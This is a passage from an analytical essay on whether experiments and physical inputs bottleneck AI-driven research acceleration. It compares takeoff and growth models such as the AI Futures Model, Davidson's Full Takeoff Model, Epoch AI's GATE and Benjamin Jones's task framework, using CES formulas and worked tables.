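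Defenders also argue that a superhuman AI researcher, by definition, does every research task better than people, so no difficult human task remains to slow it down. That answers the objection about tasks AI cannot do, but not the one about waiting for computers. Suppose a year's software progress needs at least four training runs in sequence, however well the AI chooses them. Progress can then be at most 13 times faster if each run takes a week, or about 91 times faster if each takes a day. A speedup of 2,000 would require each run to finish in about an hour. An AI with better research taste can skip unnecessary runs and may find ways to learn from shorter ones, but taste cannot shorten a run that is needed at full length.

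### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published a replacement, the AI Futures Model. It has 33 parameters and calculates the speed-up from coding, experiments and taste instead of setting it by hand at each milestone.

The model starts with coding, which it divides into many tasks, and AI can do a growing share of them. The model combines the tasks using a CES function with ρ = −2, so extra work on one task barely makes up for a lack of work on another. If AI did half of the tasks almost instantly, human coders could concentrate on the rest, and total coding labour would rise 2.8-fold.

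The model then combines coding labour, L, with computing power for experiments, C:

X = [a (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is experiment throughput. The exponent of 0.5 is a severe parallelisation penalty, since a hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much. The default ρ is about −0.155, close to the value that gave a ceiling of a hundred when a was 0.5. Finally, taste multiplies throughput, and the result drives the idea production function:

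growth rate of A = T × X × A^(−β)

Effective compute, the model's main measure of AI capability, is the efficiency of AI software (A) multiplied by the computing power used for training.

The team set the throughput parameters partly from estimates for two hypothetical cases, one in which researchers have a tenth of their usual computing power and one in which they have unlimited coding labour. In the second case, the 90 per cent range for the pace of progress runs from 2 to 201 times the ordinary pace, so the model allows for anything from a severe bottleneck to a mild one. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 20, which at ρ = −0.155 implies a weight on experiments, a, of about 0.63. With these values, a tenth of the computing power would slow research to 38 per cent of its usual pace, very close to the figure in AI 2027.

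The team assumes that a researcher with better taste than 99.9 per cent of the others gets 3.7 times as much out of experiments as the median researcher. That researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation of taste raises the yield by about 50 per cent. AI taste improves by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute rises tenfold. The company's taste is the average across its researchers, and AI replaces each person it surpasses in taste.

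The standard test shows how much of the speed-up depends on taste. The table uses the values above and a thousandfold rise in coding labour, and gives taste relative to the company's present average.

| AI's research taste | T | Standard test | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today's average | 1 | 2.9 | 20 |
| Best human researcher | 3.4 | 10 | 68 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 46 | 136 | 930 |

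Without better taste, the thousandfold rise in coding labour less than triples the pace, partly because the model penalises all extra labour, including labour from faster agents. If the penalty applied only to having 30 times as many agents, and not to their thinking 30 times faster, the speed-up would be 4.3, close to the 5 in AI 2027.

The step from tenfold to more than a hundredfold requires taste about nine standard deviations above the human median. The team's survey, which had twelve responses, covers only the range between ordinary and top researchers, where taste seems to rise by about the same factor with each standard deviation. Nobody knows whether this pattern continues beyond that range. The model includes a limit on taste, but its position is also a guess.

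The averaging may also exaggerate the gain from matching the best human. A company's best researchers often set the direction for everyone else, so their taste already affects more than their own experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this in AI 2027 by counting only half the gap between the median and the best researcher. Doing the same here would reduce the 3.4 to about 1.9, and the second row of the standard test from 10 to 5.7.

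Another difficulty is that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and old experience becomes less useful for new questions as a field moves on. If AI learns taste mainly from recent experiments, a shortage of experiments would slow the growth of T as well as X. The model instead ties taste to effective compute, so taste can keep growing while the supply of experiments stays the same.

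Better taste can accelerate progress without more chips or coding labour. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies taste by 2^m and makes the next improvement 2^β times harder to find, where m and β are parameters. Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, which happened in 38 per cent of the simulations with Lifland's parameters. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20 per cent longer than the one before, whereas in AI 2027 each had taken about 30 per cent less time. The difference comes largely from the estimate of how quickly taste improves, which the team now based on how long AI had taken to pass through the human range on various other measures.

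The new model gave a 38 per cent chance of getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence as fast as the AI 2027 median. It also made Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder about five years later. The earlier model of those dates had counted only labour, and adding experiments as an input accounted for about one of the five years.

### A simpler model without taste

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reduces the 33 parameters to 8. Kwa leaves out taste and uses a Cobb-Douglas function for labour and computing power:

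growth rate of A = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × A^(−β)

Here L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and α and ζ (zeta) determine how much labour and computing power matter. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so their effort on each one rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). If AI does 99 per cent of the tasks, human labour counts 100 times as much.

Kwa asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model did not use a Cobb-Douglas function, as he had, since the model's ρ was already close to zero. Lifland replied that with a Cobb-Douglas function, unlimited computing power would give unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which he found implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible. He adds that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he studies, so the choice of function makes little difference to his dates.

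The Cobb-Douglas function sets no upper limit on research speed, but Kwa gives labour a small weight, α, of about 0.1 to 0.35. With fixed computing power, a thousandfold rise in labour therefore speeds up research by a factor of between 2 and 11. He still forecasts 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, because computing power also keeps growing, by 2.6 times a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. We can therefore infer little from his forecast about what AI could do with a fixed supply of experiments. Kwa warns that he is predicting when AI will automate research, and that progress afterwards could be faster if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

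### Simulations with a fixed stock of chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, holds computing power constant. The simulation starts when 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. This raises cognitive labour 900-fold, almost the same increase as in the standard test.

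Davidson and Houlden need three main estimates:

- The initial speed-up of software progress is between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.
- The return to software research, r, is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates at first if r is above 1.
- Software can become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits, which are 6 to 16 factors of ten away. The return falls towards zero as the limit approaches.

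They find a probability of about 60 per cent that AI makes at least three years of progress in one year, and about 20 per cent that it makes at least ten. The probabilities of the same progress in four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. These are years of total AI progress at the recent pace. Half of that progress came from more computing power, so software has to make six years of progress in one year to produce three years of total progress.

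The initial speed-up largely determines these results. Davidson and Houlden draw it from a distribution in which each doubling between 2 and 32 is equally likely. If the pace never changed, three years of progress would require an initial speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60 per cent chance of being drawn, and ten years would require at least 20, which has a 17 per cent chance. The full simulations give 57 and 18 per cent, so acceleration in some runs and slowdown in others almost cancel out.

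The median values suggest why. Since 900 times the labour gives an eightfold speed-up, the pace is proportional to labour raised to the power of about 0.31. With r at 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency then takes only 3 or 4 per cent less time than the one before, and this small saving disappears as software nears its limits.

Experiments therefore affect the forecast mainly through the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden use a Cobb-Douglas function, so experiments never become a complete bottleneck. They base their range for the initial speed-up partly on surveys, including the survey of five employees that Kokotajlo and Lifland used. They also cite AI 2027's estimates for comparable AI systems, including the factor of 21 for thirty times the speed and thirty times the researchers, and the factor of 417 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had rejected. Agreement between the two forecasts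 is partly a result of using the same few respondents.

They rule out thirty years of progress in one year unless AI finds a new paradigm, a fundamentally different way to build AI. AI companies' effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so thirty years of progress would require thirty tenfold increases, and they estimate that software can provide at most sixteen more. This argument has little to do with experiments. They describe the distance to software's limit as hugely uncertain and their estimate of it as involving a fair amount of guesswork.

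In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the probability of an explosion faster than the AI 2027 median is about 20 per cent. Much of the disagreement concerns r, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 4. They argue that Davidson mostly measures how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match an old system. Newer algorithms may also gain abilities that older ones could not reach with any realistic amount of computing power, just as Magnus Carlsen would never match the best chess programs however long he studied. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for such gains, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is not enough.

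### Acceleration inside AI companies in 2026

Both AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model imply that AI should already be speeding up research somewhat. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They changed their forecasts mainly because the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, faster than they had assumed. This trend measures what AI can do, and gives little evidence of how much faster a company's research goes as a result.

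For its next update, the AI Futures Project turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, staff estimated it at 4 on average. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for all labour in AI research, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Kokotajlo settled on 2.

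He assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles every five months, and that companies could do without human coders once uplift reaches about 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The five-month estimate depends heavily on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The earlier figure came from a group selected for heavy use of the company's coding tool, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable.

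In the AI Futures Model, even a large coding uplift produces a small gain in research speed. The table applies the throughput formula with its default ρ and three ceilings from the team's 90 per cent range, holding taste and computing power constant.

| Coding uplift | Ceiling 2 | Ceiling 20 | Ceiling 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| 32 | 1.17 | 1.81 | 2.49 |

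The last row gives the median uplift at which AI replaces all human coders in the full model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Every entry for an uplift of 2 or 4 is well below 2, so the model would predict this finding whether the staff survey or the lower estimates are right. The finding also fits a much more pessimistic view in which experiments are already the main limit. Anthropic's report would have been informative only if uplift had reached several tens without the pace doubling, or if the pace had already doubled.

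Measurements of taste could test the more important part of the forecasts. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. After seeing this work, Lifland raised his estimate of the ratio between top and median taste from 3.7 to 4, and his estimate of how fast AI taste improves by about a tenth. If AI already had the taste of a company's best researchers in daily work, the model would predict about a threefold speed-up from taste alone. Anthropic has not seen even a twofold speed-up, so either the tasks capture only part of what good researchers do, or companies have not yet let AI choose many of their experiments.

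Other benchmarks show how hard taste is to measure. *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm* tests whether models can predict which research approaches will succeed before anyone tries them, using how quickly papers gain citations as the measure. But papers can gain citations because their topics are popular as well as because their results are useful. Anthropic's benchmark scores models on whether they agree with experienced AI safety researchers about proposals on which those researchers agree with one another. Such a test can show that AI has matched human taste but not surpassed it, and the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend on taste far beyond the human level.

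A direct test would give AI and expert researchers the same computing budget, let each choose which experiments to run, and compare the improvements they find. AI could score higher than the experts on this test, which is impossible when the score is agreement with experts. The test would also show whether good research taste on small experiments carries over to large ones.

The AI Futures Project has made its model account more strictly for waiting. In the original version, better software took effect at once, but a company has to train a new model before it can use most improvements. The project now simulates these training runs, which slows the progress it forecasts and makes very fast transitions less likely. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland in making the forecasts, also allows for unforeseen steps that must happen one after another. In a quarter of his simulations,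 going from automated coding to AI that matches top experts in nearly everything takes at least six months, whatever the model's other parameters imply.

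## Experiments as tasks left over in models of the whole economy

Economists who model the whole economy need a description of research that fits hospitals and steelworks as well as AI companies, which do most of their research on computers. They usually treat research as a list of tasks. For a new drug, the list might include choosing a target in the body, designing molecules, making them, testing them in mice and analysing the results. AI takes over some of these tasks, while people and equipment do the rest. Experiments limit progress as long as AI has not taken them over.

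The tasks combine through the CES function, with ρ now measuring how well more work on one task can make up for less work on another. When ρ is negative, a project with any number of excellent designs but no mouse tests produces nothing.

Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. As in Kwa's model, the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, so the effort on each rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If AI only matches people's output on its own tasks, research goes faster by that factor. If AI does its tasks in unlimited quantity, the gain is larger:

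greatest speed-up = 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

| Share of tasks AI does | AI only matches people | ρ = −2 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Part of each gain depends on people moving to the remaining tasks, which is doubtful when those tasks are hands-on experiments. A computational chemist may learn to run a synthesis, but extra staff cannot shorten a two-year toxicity study. If nobody moves, the exponent falls by one, so at ρ = −0.5 automating half of the tasks gives at most a fourfold gain instead of an eightfold one.

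### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. His best guess is that training AI able to do all the tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20 per cent, though he considers anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible.

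Davidson then simulates how quickly the world would cover that distance. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation has three CES functions at its core: one for goods and services, one for research on chips and one for research on AI software. Better chips and software allow larger training runs, which let AI do more tasks and so speed up research on chips and software. With his best guesses, the transition takes about 5 years, compared with about 12 if AI automated nothing. When he varies the inputs over 10,000 simulations, the median is about 3 years.

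In this model, AI accelerates research only on chips and AI software. Davidson says he does not model the automation of research in general. Technology elsewhere in the economy improves at a rate he sets in advance, however capable AI becomes.

In these models, experiments are part of a fixed fraction of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. In chip research these tasks need machines and equipment, and in software research they need computing power for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that, without additional equipment, unlimited AI able to do all cognitive tasks would make chip research at most about 100 times faster and raise world output at most about sixfold.

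How close the standard test comes to those ceilings depends on ρ. If ρ between thinking and equipment is −0.5, a ceiling of 100 implies a weight of 0.1 on equipment, and the test makes chip research about 61 times faster. If ρ is −0.25, the same ceiling implies a weight of about 0.32, and the test makes chip research 27 times faster. For the world's output, which has a ceiling of six, the test gives 5.5 when ρ is −0.5 and 4.1 when it is −0.25.

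In Davidson's simulation, once investors recognise AI's potential, spending on both people and equipment for chip research grows by about 17 per cent a year, doubling roughly every four years. The ceiling set by equipment therefore rises over time.

Davidson also tested which assumptions most affect the length of the transition by moving each one from a cautious to an aggressive value. The computing power needed to train fully capable AI ranked first, the parallelisation penalty third, and the parameter for how much the remaining cognitive tasks hold back research sixth. This ranking is little help in judging the effect of experiments, because the transition ends when AI can do all the cognitive tasks, and the limit set by equipment matters most after that. Davidson discusses this later period only briefly. He expects much more capable AI within a year, but lists physical experiments among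 the things that could slow progress in chips.

### Epoch AI's GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a similar simulation of the world economy in which a planner decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital. The planner funds research on chips and on AI software, and in both an idea production function turns spending directly into better technology, without distinguishing researchers from experiments. AI speeds up this research only indirectly, by making the economy richer and so increasing the research budget. For users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck, Epoch AI suggests lowering the exponent on spending, which corresponds to λ.

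The planner divides computing power between training AI and running it. The model does not separately represent computing power for experiments, so it does not address whether AI research runs short of it.

Goods production does have bottlenecks, because labour tasks combine through a CES function with a negative ρ. Users can set ρ. The result combines with capital and a factor in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose AI does half of the tasks in unlimited quantity, capital has not yet grown and the exponent on labour is 0.6, an illustrative value. If displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks, output rises 2.3-fold at ρ = −1, 3.5-fold at ρ = −0.5 and 12-fold at ρ = −0.2. If they cannot move, output rises only 2.3-fold at ρ = −0.5. Epoch AI offers both settings, and describes free movement as a relatively aggressive assumption and no movement as an extremely conservative one.

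In Epoch AI's model, tasks differ only in how much effective compute AI needs to do them. The model doesn't distinguish thinking from manual work, so it treats a hands-on laboratory task as just a hard task, which stops being a bottleneck once training runs are large enough. Epoch AI acknowledges that the distinction could matter a great deal, because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world.

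*GATE* holds all other technology constant. Epoch AI says that leaving out AI's effect on research in general may make its estimates too conservative. Including that effect would, for many settings, make growth accelerate without limit, which the planner's calculation cannot handle. In the other direction, Epoch AI notes that the model ignores AI's need for training data, which can be especially costly to gather for tasks that rely on physical experiments.

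Neither *GATE* nor the Full Takeoff Model includes physical experiments outside AI and chip research, such as clinical trials, crop trials and tests of new materials. Forecasters therefore cannot use the models' growth rates as evidence about how quickly medicine or energy technology would advance.

### What a single field gains

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones applies the task approach to any field of research. The measure of progress could be the survival of heart patients or the efficiency of solar cells. His parameter for substitution between research tasks, θ, plays the same role as ρ. He assumes that a laboratory spends a fixed budget to make progress as fast as possible.

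The budget makes an important difference. Take a laboratory that spends $9 million a year, of which $3 million goes on machines and $6 million on people, close to the one-third share for non-labour costs that Jones takes from official statistics. Let θ be −1. AI takes over half of the people's tasks, and both these and the existing machine tasks become so productive that they cost almost nothing. The gain has two parts:

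- The remaining human tasks used to take $3 million, a third of the budget. At θ = −1, making everything else abundant triples the pace even if the laboratory does no more of these tasks than before.
- The laboratory can now spend all $9 million on the remaining tasks. It does three times as many of them, which triples the pace again.

Research therefore goes nine times faster. If machines did half of all tasks at the start and become only 10 times as productive, the same calculation gives a speedup of 4.1 times. The speedup is 6.8 times if they become 100 times as productive and 8.2 times if they become 1,000 times as productive.

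The standard test includes only the first part of the gain because it holds experiments fixed. If the remaining tasks are experiments and the laboratory cannot run more of them, the speed-up is threefold, as in the fixed-share formula when s is a third. The table shows how many of the tasks people now do would have to pass to AI for a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up, if AI did its tasks in unlimited quantity.

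| θ | Tenfold, laboratory buys more of the remaining work | Hundredfold, laboratory buys more | Tenfold, remaining work fixed | Hundredfold, remaining work fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30% | 68% | 53% | 85% |
| −1 | 53% | 85% | 85% | 98.5% |
| −2 | 68% | 93% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

Jones draws attention to the 53 per cent. At θ = −1, the data centre full of geniuses that Amodei imagines cannot produce a tenfold speed-up in a field where more than about half of the human tasks cannot be done on a computer.

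These figures are generous because they assume that everything in the non-labour budget, including telescopes, centrifuges and buildings, improves as much as AI does. Jones considers a case in which AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks and no human ones. Even infinite productivity on those tasks then speeds up research by only 44 per cent.

The same assumption limits what full automation can achieve. If other equipment keeps its sixth of the original budget and does not improve, AI that did every human task in unlimited quantity would speed up research 36-fold. If the quantity of equipment were also fixed, the speed-up would be sixfold. At θ = −1, a hundredfold speed-up would also require better equipment.

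Jones assumes that research does not affect the prices of people and equipment, on the grounds that it is only about 3 per cent of the economy. This is reasonable for one laboratory, but if AI sped up every field at once, researchers in all of them would need more microscopes, technicians and trial patients. Prices would rise, and the results would move towards the two right-hand columns of the table until suppliers caught up.

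### Evidence on the strength of bottlenecks

Jones bases his value of θ mainly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They compared the past records of collaborators on papers and patents with the success of their joint work. θ was negative in all of the hundreds of fields they studied, with a median of about −1. The study measures how well a strong team member makes up for a weak one, which may differ from how well abundant analysis makes up for scarce experiments.

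Jones also points out that a computer does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like as much. He takes this as strong evidence of a low θ, but it also fits a θ of zero if regressions had a small weight in research to begin with. At θ = 0, a billionfold gain in a task with a weight of 1 per cent would speed up research by only 23 per cent. Amodei offers AlphaFold as proof of what AI can do, while Jones cites it as another example of a bottleneck, because a huge gain in predicting protein shapes has not sped up drug design very much.

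Tests that break real research into its parts would give better evidence. Jones points to PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded steps. The best AI system in the 2025 study completed 21 per cent of them. Newer systems are much more capable, but even a high score could mislead, because a benchmark score is an ordinary average, which implicitly sets θ to 1. An AI that completed 90 per cent of the steps and failed the rest would score 90, but if θ were zero or below, it would achieve nothing unless someone did the missing steps. Jones suggests measuring θ directly by varying the effort put into each task and observing the effect on the final result.

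### Whether slow fields hold back fast ones

Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Jones expects AI to accelerate mathematics far more than drug development. The effect on the economy depends on how the fields combine. For example, productivity might grow by 20 per cent a year in half of the economy and by 2 per cent in the other half, with the two halves combined through a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

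| How the halves combine | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | 11% | 15% | 17% | 19% |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Complements (ρ = −1) | 11% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

If the halves are substitutes, people spend a growing share of their money on what the fast half produces, and growth approaches 20 per cent. If they are complements, the fast half's products become so cheap that they take up a shrinking share of spending, and growth falls towards the rate of the slow half. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

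Jones thinks that complementarity holds between fields as well as within them, and calls the combination a "double bottleneck". For example, a person depends on many organs, so a cure for heart disease still leaves them exposed to cancer and dementia. A tenfold acceleration of economic growth would therefore require AI to overcome the bottlenecks in a large share of all research.

He adds that a much smaller acceleration would still matter. In his case with a 44 per cent gain, annual productivity growth would rise from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent. After 150 years, living standards would be nearly 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

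### The weak-link argument and the reply to it

Charles Jones, a different economist, has applied this reasoning to AI under the name "weak links", meaning that the worst-performing tasks in a chain limit the whole. Jones and Tonetti studied productivity growth in individual tasks in major American industries and found that the productivity of machines had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

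They then modelled a future in which automation spreads through the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but only slowly, because the tasks still done by people hold back the rest. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) report in *AI in Science*, a review of the economics of AI in research, that output is 4 per cent above the path of constant growth after 20 years and 19 per cent above it after 40. That adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over the first 20 years and 0.7 over the second 20.

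Agrawal and colleagues also report a simpler calculation by Charles Jones. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third of the economy, and he finds that automating all of it without limit would raise output by only 50 per cent. The CES ceiling gives the same figure when the other two-thirds of the economy stays fixed and ρ is −1. Output would rise 2.25-fold if ρ were −0.5 and 7.6-fold if it were −0.2.

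Those who expect faster growth can reply that technological progress is an average over many fields, so rapid progress in a few of them can raise the average. If computing makes up 5 per cent of the economy and its productivity doubles every year, it adds 5 percentage points to overall growth even if nothing else improves.

This is correct at any given moment, but the weights in the average change. If computing's productivity doubled every year for ten years, it would end up about a thousand times as high. If σ between computing and everything else were 0.5, computing's share of the economy would by then have fallen to less than a hundredth of one per cent, and it would add almost nothing to growth. At a σ of 0.9, its share would still be about 2.4 per cent, and it would add 2.4 percentage points to annual growth. How long fast-growing fields can keep average growth high depends on how close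 σ is to 1.

The reply is stronger if fast fields also create new products that people want to buy, because those fields' share of spending then need not fall. It is also stronger if progress means discoveries instead of economic output. Completing a century of mathematics in a year would speed up mathematics a hundredfold, whatever happened to steel production, but it would be little evidence of how soon people would live longer or pay less for housing.

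### Acemoglu's and Amodei's expectations

Agrawal and colleagues use two forecasts to show how widely expectations differ. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.55 per cent and output by at most 0.90 per cent in total over ten years. Amodei made his tenfold forecast for biology the same year.

Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from what they cover. Acemoglu calculated the savings from using AI for existing tasks in the production of goods and services. He left out changes to how science is done because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. Amodei's forecast is about a single field of science. Both could be right for a while, since a drug discovered in the fifth year might not reach patients until the twelfth. But their forecasts for the economy are incompatible, because even 10 per cent annual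 growth, the low end of what Amodei suggested, would increase output 2.6-fold over a decade.

Agrawal and colleagues think it is too early to tell who is right. They note that the heads of AI companies know the technology best but also benefit from optimism when they raise money. Their own model divides research into four stages: asking questions, generating ideas, designing what to test and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the stages together, so doubling the productivity of any one stage doubles the pace of discovery. A lagging stage therefore slows discovery but never caps its pace.

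Multiplying the contributions of design and testing makes sense because better designs make each test more valuable, as research taste does in the AI Futures Model. But if one test in ten succeeds now, perfect designs could make testing at most ten times as productive, unless each success also became more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain essential over about the next ten years, and do not use the model to forecast a tenfold acceleration. They would call even a doubling of annual growth, from 2 to 4 per cent, transformational.

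### Feedback between research domains

Weak links slow growth less if progress in one field speeds up research in others. In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which included this feedback, growth became explosive within six years even though people did 95 per cent of the research outside software.

A rough calculation with numbers from Davidson's 2023 report shows how automating so little can be enough. In the historical data he used, each doubling of cumulative spending on AI software research led to about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research led to about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. Better software or better chips let a company run more AI researchers.

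Suppose thinking has a weight of one-third in software research, experiments have a weight of two-thirds, and AI does all the thinking. Doubling the number of AI researchers then produces only 0.42 of a doubling in software efficiency (1.25 times one-third). Each round brings a smaller increase in AI researchers than the last, and progress slows.

If AI also does 12 per cent of chip research, the same doubling of AI researchers yields another 0.6 of a doubling through better chips, bringing the total to slightly more than one doubling. Each round is then larger than the one before, so growth accelerates. Better chips also let software researchers run more experiments. With this effect included, AI needs to do only about 6 per cent of chip research for growth to accelerate.

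In this loop, progress in one domain loosens the experimental bottleneck in another. But the calculation uses Cobb-Douglas functions, in which the weight of AI's tasks never changes. If ρ is −0.5 and AI's tasks start with a weight of 10 per cent in chip research, a tenfold increase in AI's output on them reduces that weight to about 3.4 per cent. The total would then be below one, and growth would slow again unless AI took over new tasks faster than the ones it already does lost weight. In chip research, those new tasks would eventually have to include the physical tests.

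The time needed to build chip factories also limits the loop. *GATE* cites a range of 1.6 to 2.2 years for building one and starting production, so a loop that depends on new factories can run only about three times in six years.

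## More laboratories, robots and simulation: loosening the physical limit

People could loosen the physical limit on research by building more laboratories, instruments and robots, as well as chip factories, which take about two years to build. Simulations could also replace some experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on all of this in their forecast for technology as a whole. They think the world will more likely than not make a century of technological progress in the decade after AI systems match human researchers.

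Without a physical limit, they calculate, research effort has to rise about 600-fold over that decade. To allow for experiments, a footnote splits effort into two inputs:

effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

C is cognitive labour, and P is physical labour and equipment. The function is Cobb-Douglas, so a shortage of equipment slows research but never caps it. The exponent of 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that pays for labour.

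If P stays fixed, the pace depends on C raised to the power of 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.525. Reaching ten times the old pace then takes about 80 times as much cognitive labour, compared with 21.5 times when thinking is the only input. To hold that pace as ideas get harder to find, cognitive labour must also grow by roughly 60 per cent a year instead of 40. In total, it must rise nearly 10,000-fold over the decade.

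MacAskill and Moorhouse reach the same figure with a rougher calculation. They round the requirement without physical limits up to 1,000, then add a tenfold margin for experiments and equipment. That margin is about what their formula gives if laboratories do not grow at all, so it leaves no extra room if the formula understates the physical limit.

In the standard test, the formula gives a speed-up of about 38, down from 178 when thinking is the only input but still far above ten. In the conservative scenario, cognitive research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which is a thousand times the 10,000-fold rise the forecast requires. Solving the equation with P fixed gives about 170 years of ordinary progress in ten years.

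The size of this surplus depends on which of the paper's figures one uses. In the table for the conservative scenario, a 10,000-fold gain in algorithms and a 1,000-fold growth in computing power combine to give a ten-million-fold increase, but the concluding argument uses a ten-billion-fold increase. The larger figure is probably a slip, because the smaller one matches the table's rows and an earlier passage. With ten billion, the same calculation would give about 280 years of progress instead of 170.

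### How much depends on the formula

The exponent of 0.7 counts all research labour as cognitive. But researchers spend much of their time pipetting, building apparatus and looking after animals, which belongs in P. If half of research labour is hands-on, the exponent on C falls to 0.35, and a tenfold pace takes about 6,400 times as much cognitive labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could also do some of the work that laboratories now buy as something other than labour, which would raise the exponent. In their conservative scenario with P fixed, a century of progress in a decade needs an exponent of at least 0.49. The forecast would therefore fail if more than about 30 per cent of the labour bill paid for physical work, unless physical inputs grew.

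Researchers at AI companies may give physical inputs an even larger weight. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that the company's Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times more computing power, which implies an exponent of about 0.7. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, ten times more physical input makes research only 1.7 times faster. The guess doesn't isolate the effect of computing power on research, because more computing power also allows larger final training runs.

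The choice of a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets ρ to 0, also matters. If ρ is instead −0.3, which is close to the estimates from American patents, and the weight on physical inputs stays at 0.3, effort can rise at most 55-fold, far short of 600-fold. Even with unlimited thinking from the first day, the decade would bring only about 65 years of progress. To raise effort 600-fold, physical inputs would have to grow at least elevenfold.

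The formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Trammell, in which the pace rises only with the logarithm of effort, is more restrictive still:

speed-up = 1 + 0.75 × ln(growth in effort)

A ten-million-fold rise in effort then gives only about a 13-fold speed-up. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear", particularly because the calculation ignores ideas getting harder to find.

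The 13-fold speed-up overstates the case, because research reaches that pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, the average speed-up is about 7, which yields 70 years of progress in the decade. If ideas also get harder to find at the usual rate, that falls to about 38 years. In the aggressive scenario, effort grows a hundred-trillion-fold, but the decade still yields only about 53 years of progress.

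The table compares these formulas when physical inputs stay fixed. The last column covers ten years of the conservative scenario, with β at 2.4, and gives progress as the number of years it would have taken at the old pace of 1.25 per cent.

| Formula | Standard test, first day | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is the only input | 178 | 280 |
| Cobb-Douglas, weight of 0.3 on physical inputs | 38 | 170 |
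| Cobb-Douglas, weight of 0.65 on physical inputs | 6.1 | 58 |
| CES with ρ = −0.3, weight of 0.3 on physical inputs | 11 | 50 |
| Logarithmic | 6.2 | 38 |

Only the top two rows reach a century of progress. In the CES row, the first-day speed-up in the standard test is above ten, but the decade brings only half a century because ideas get harder to find and more thinking adds less and less.

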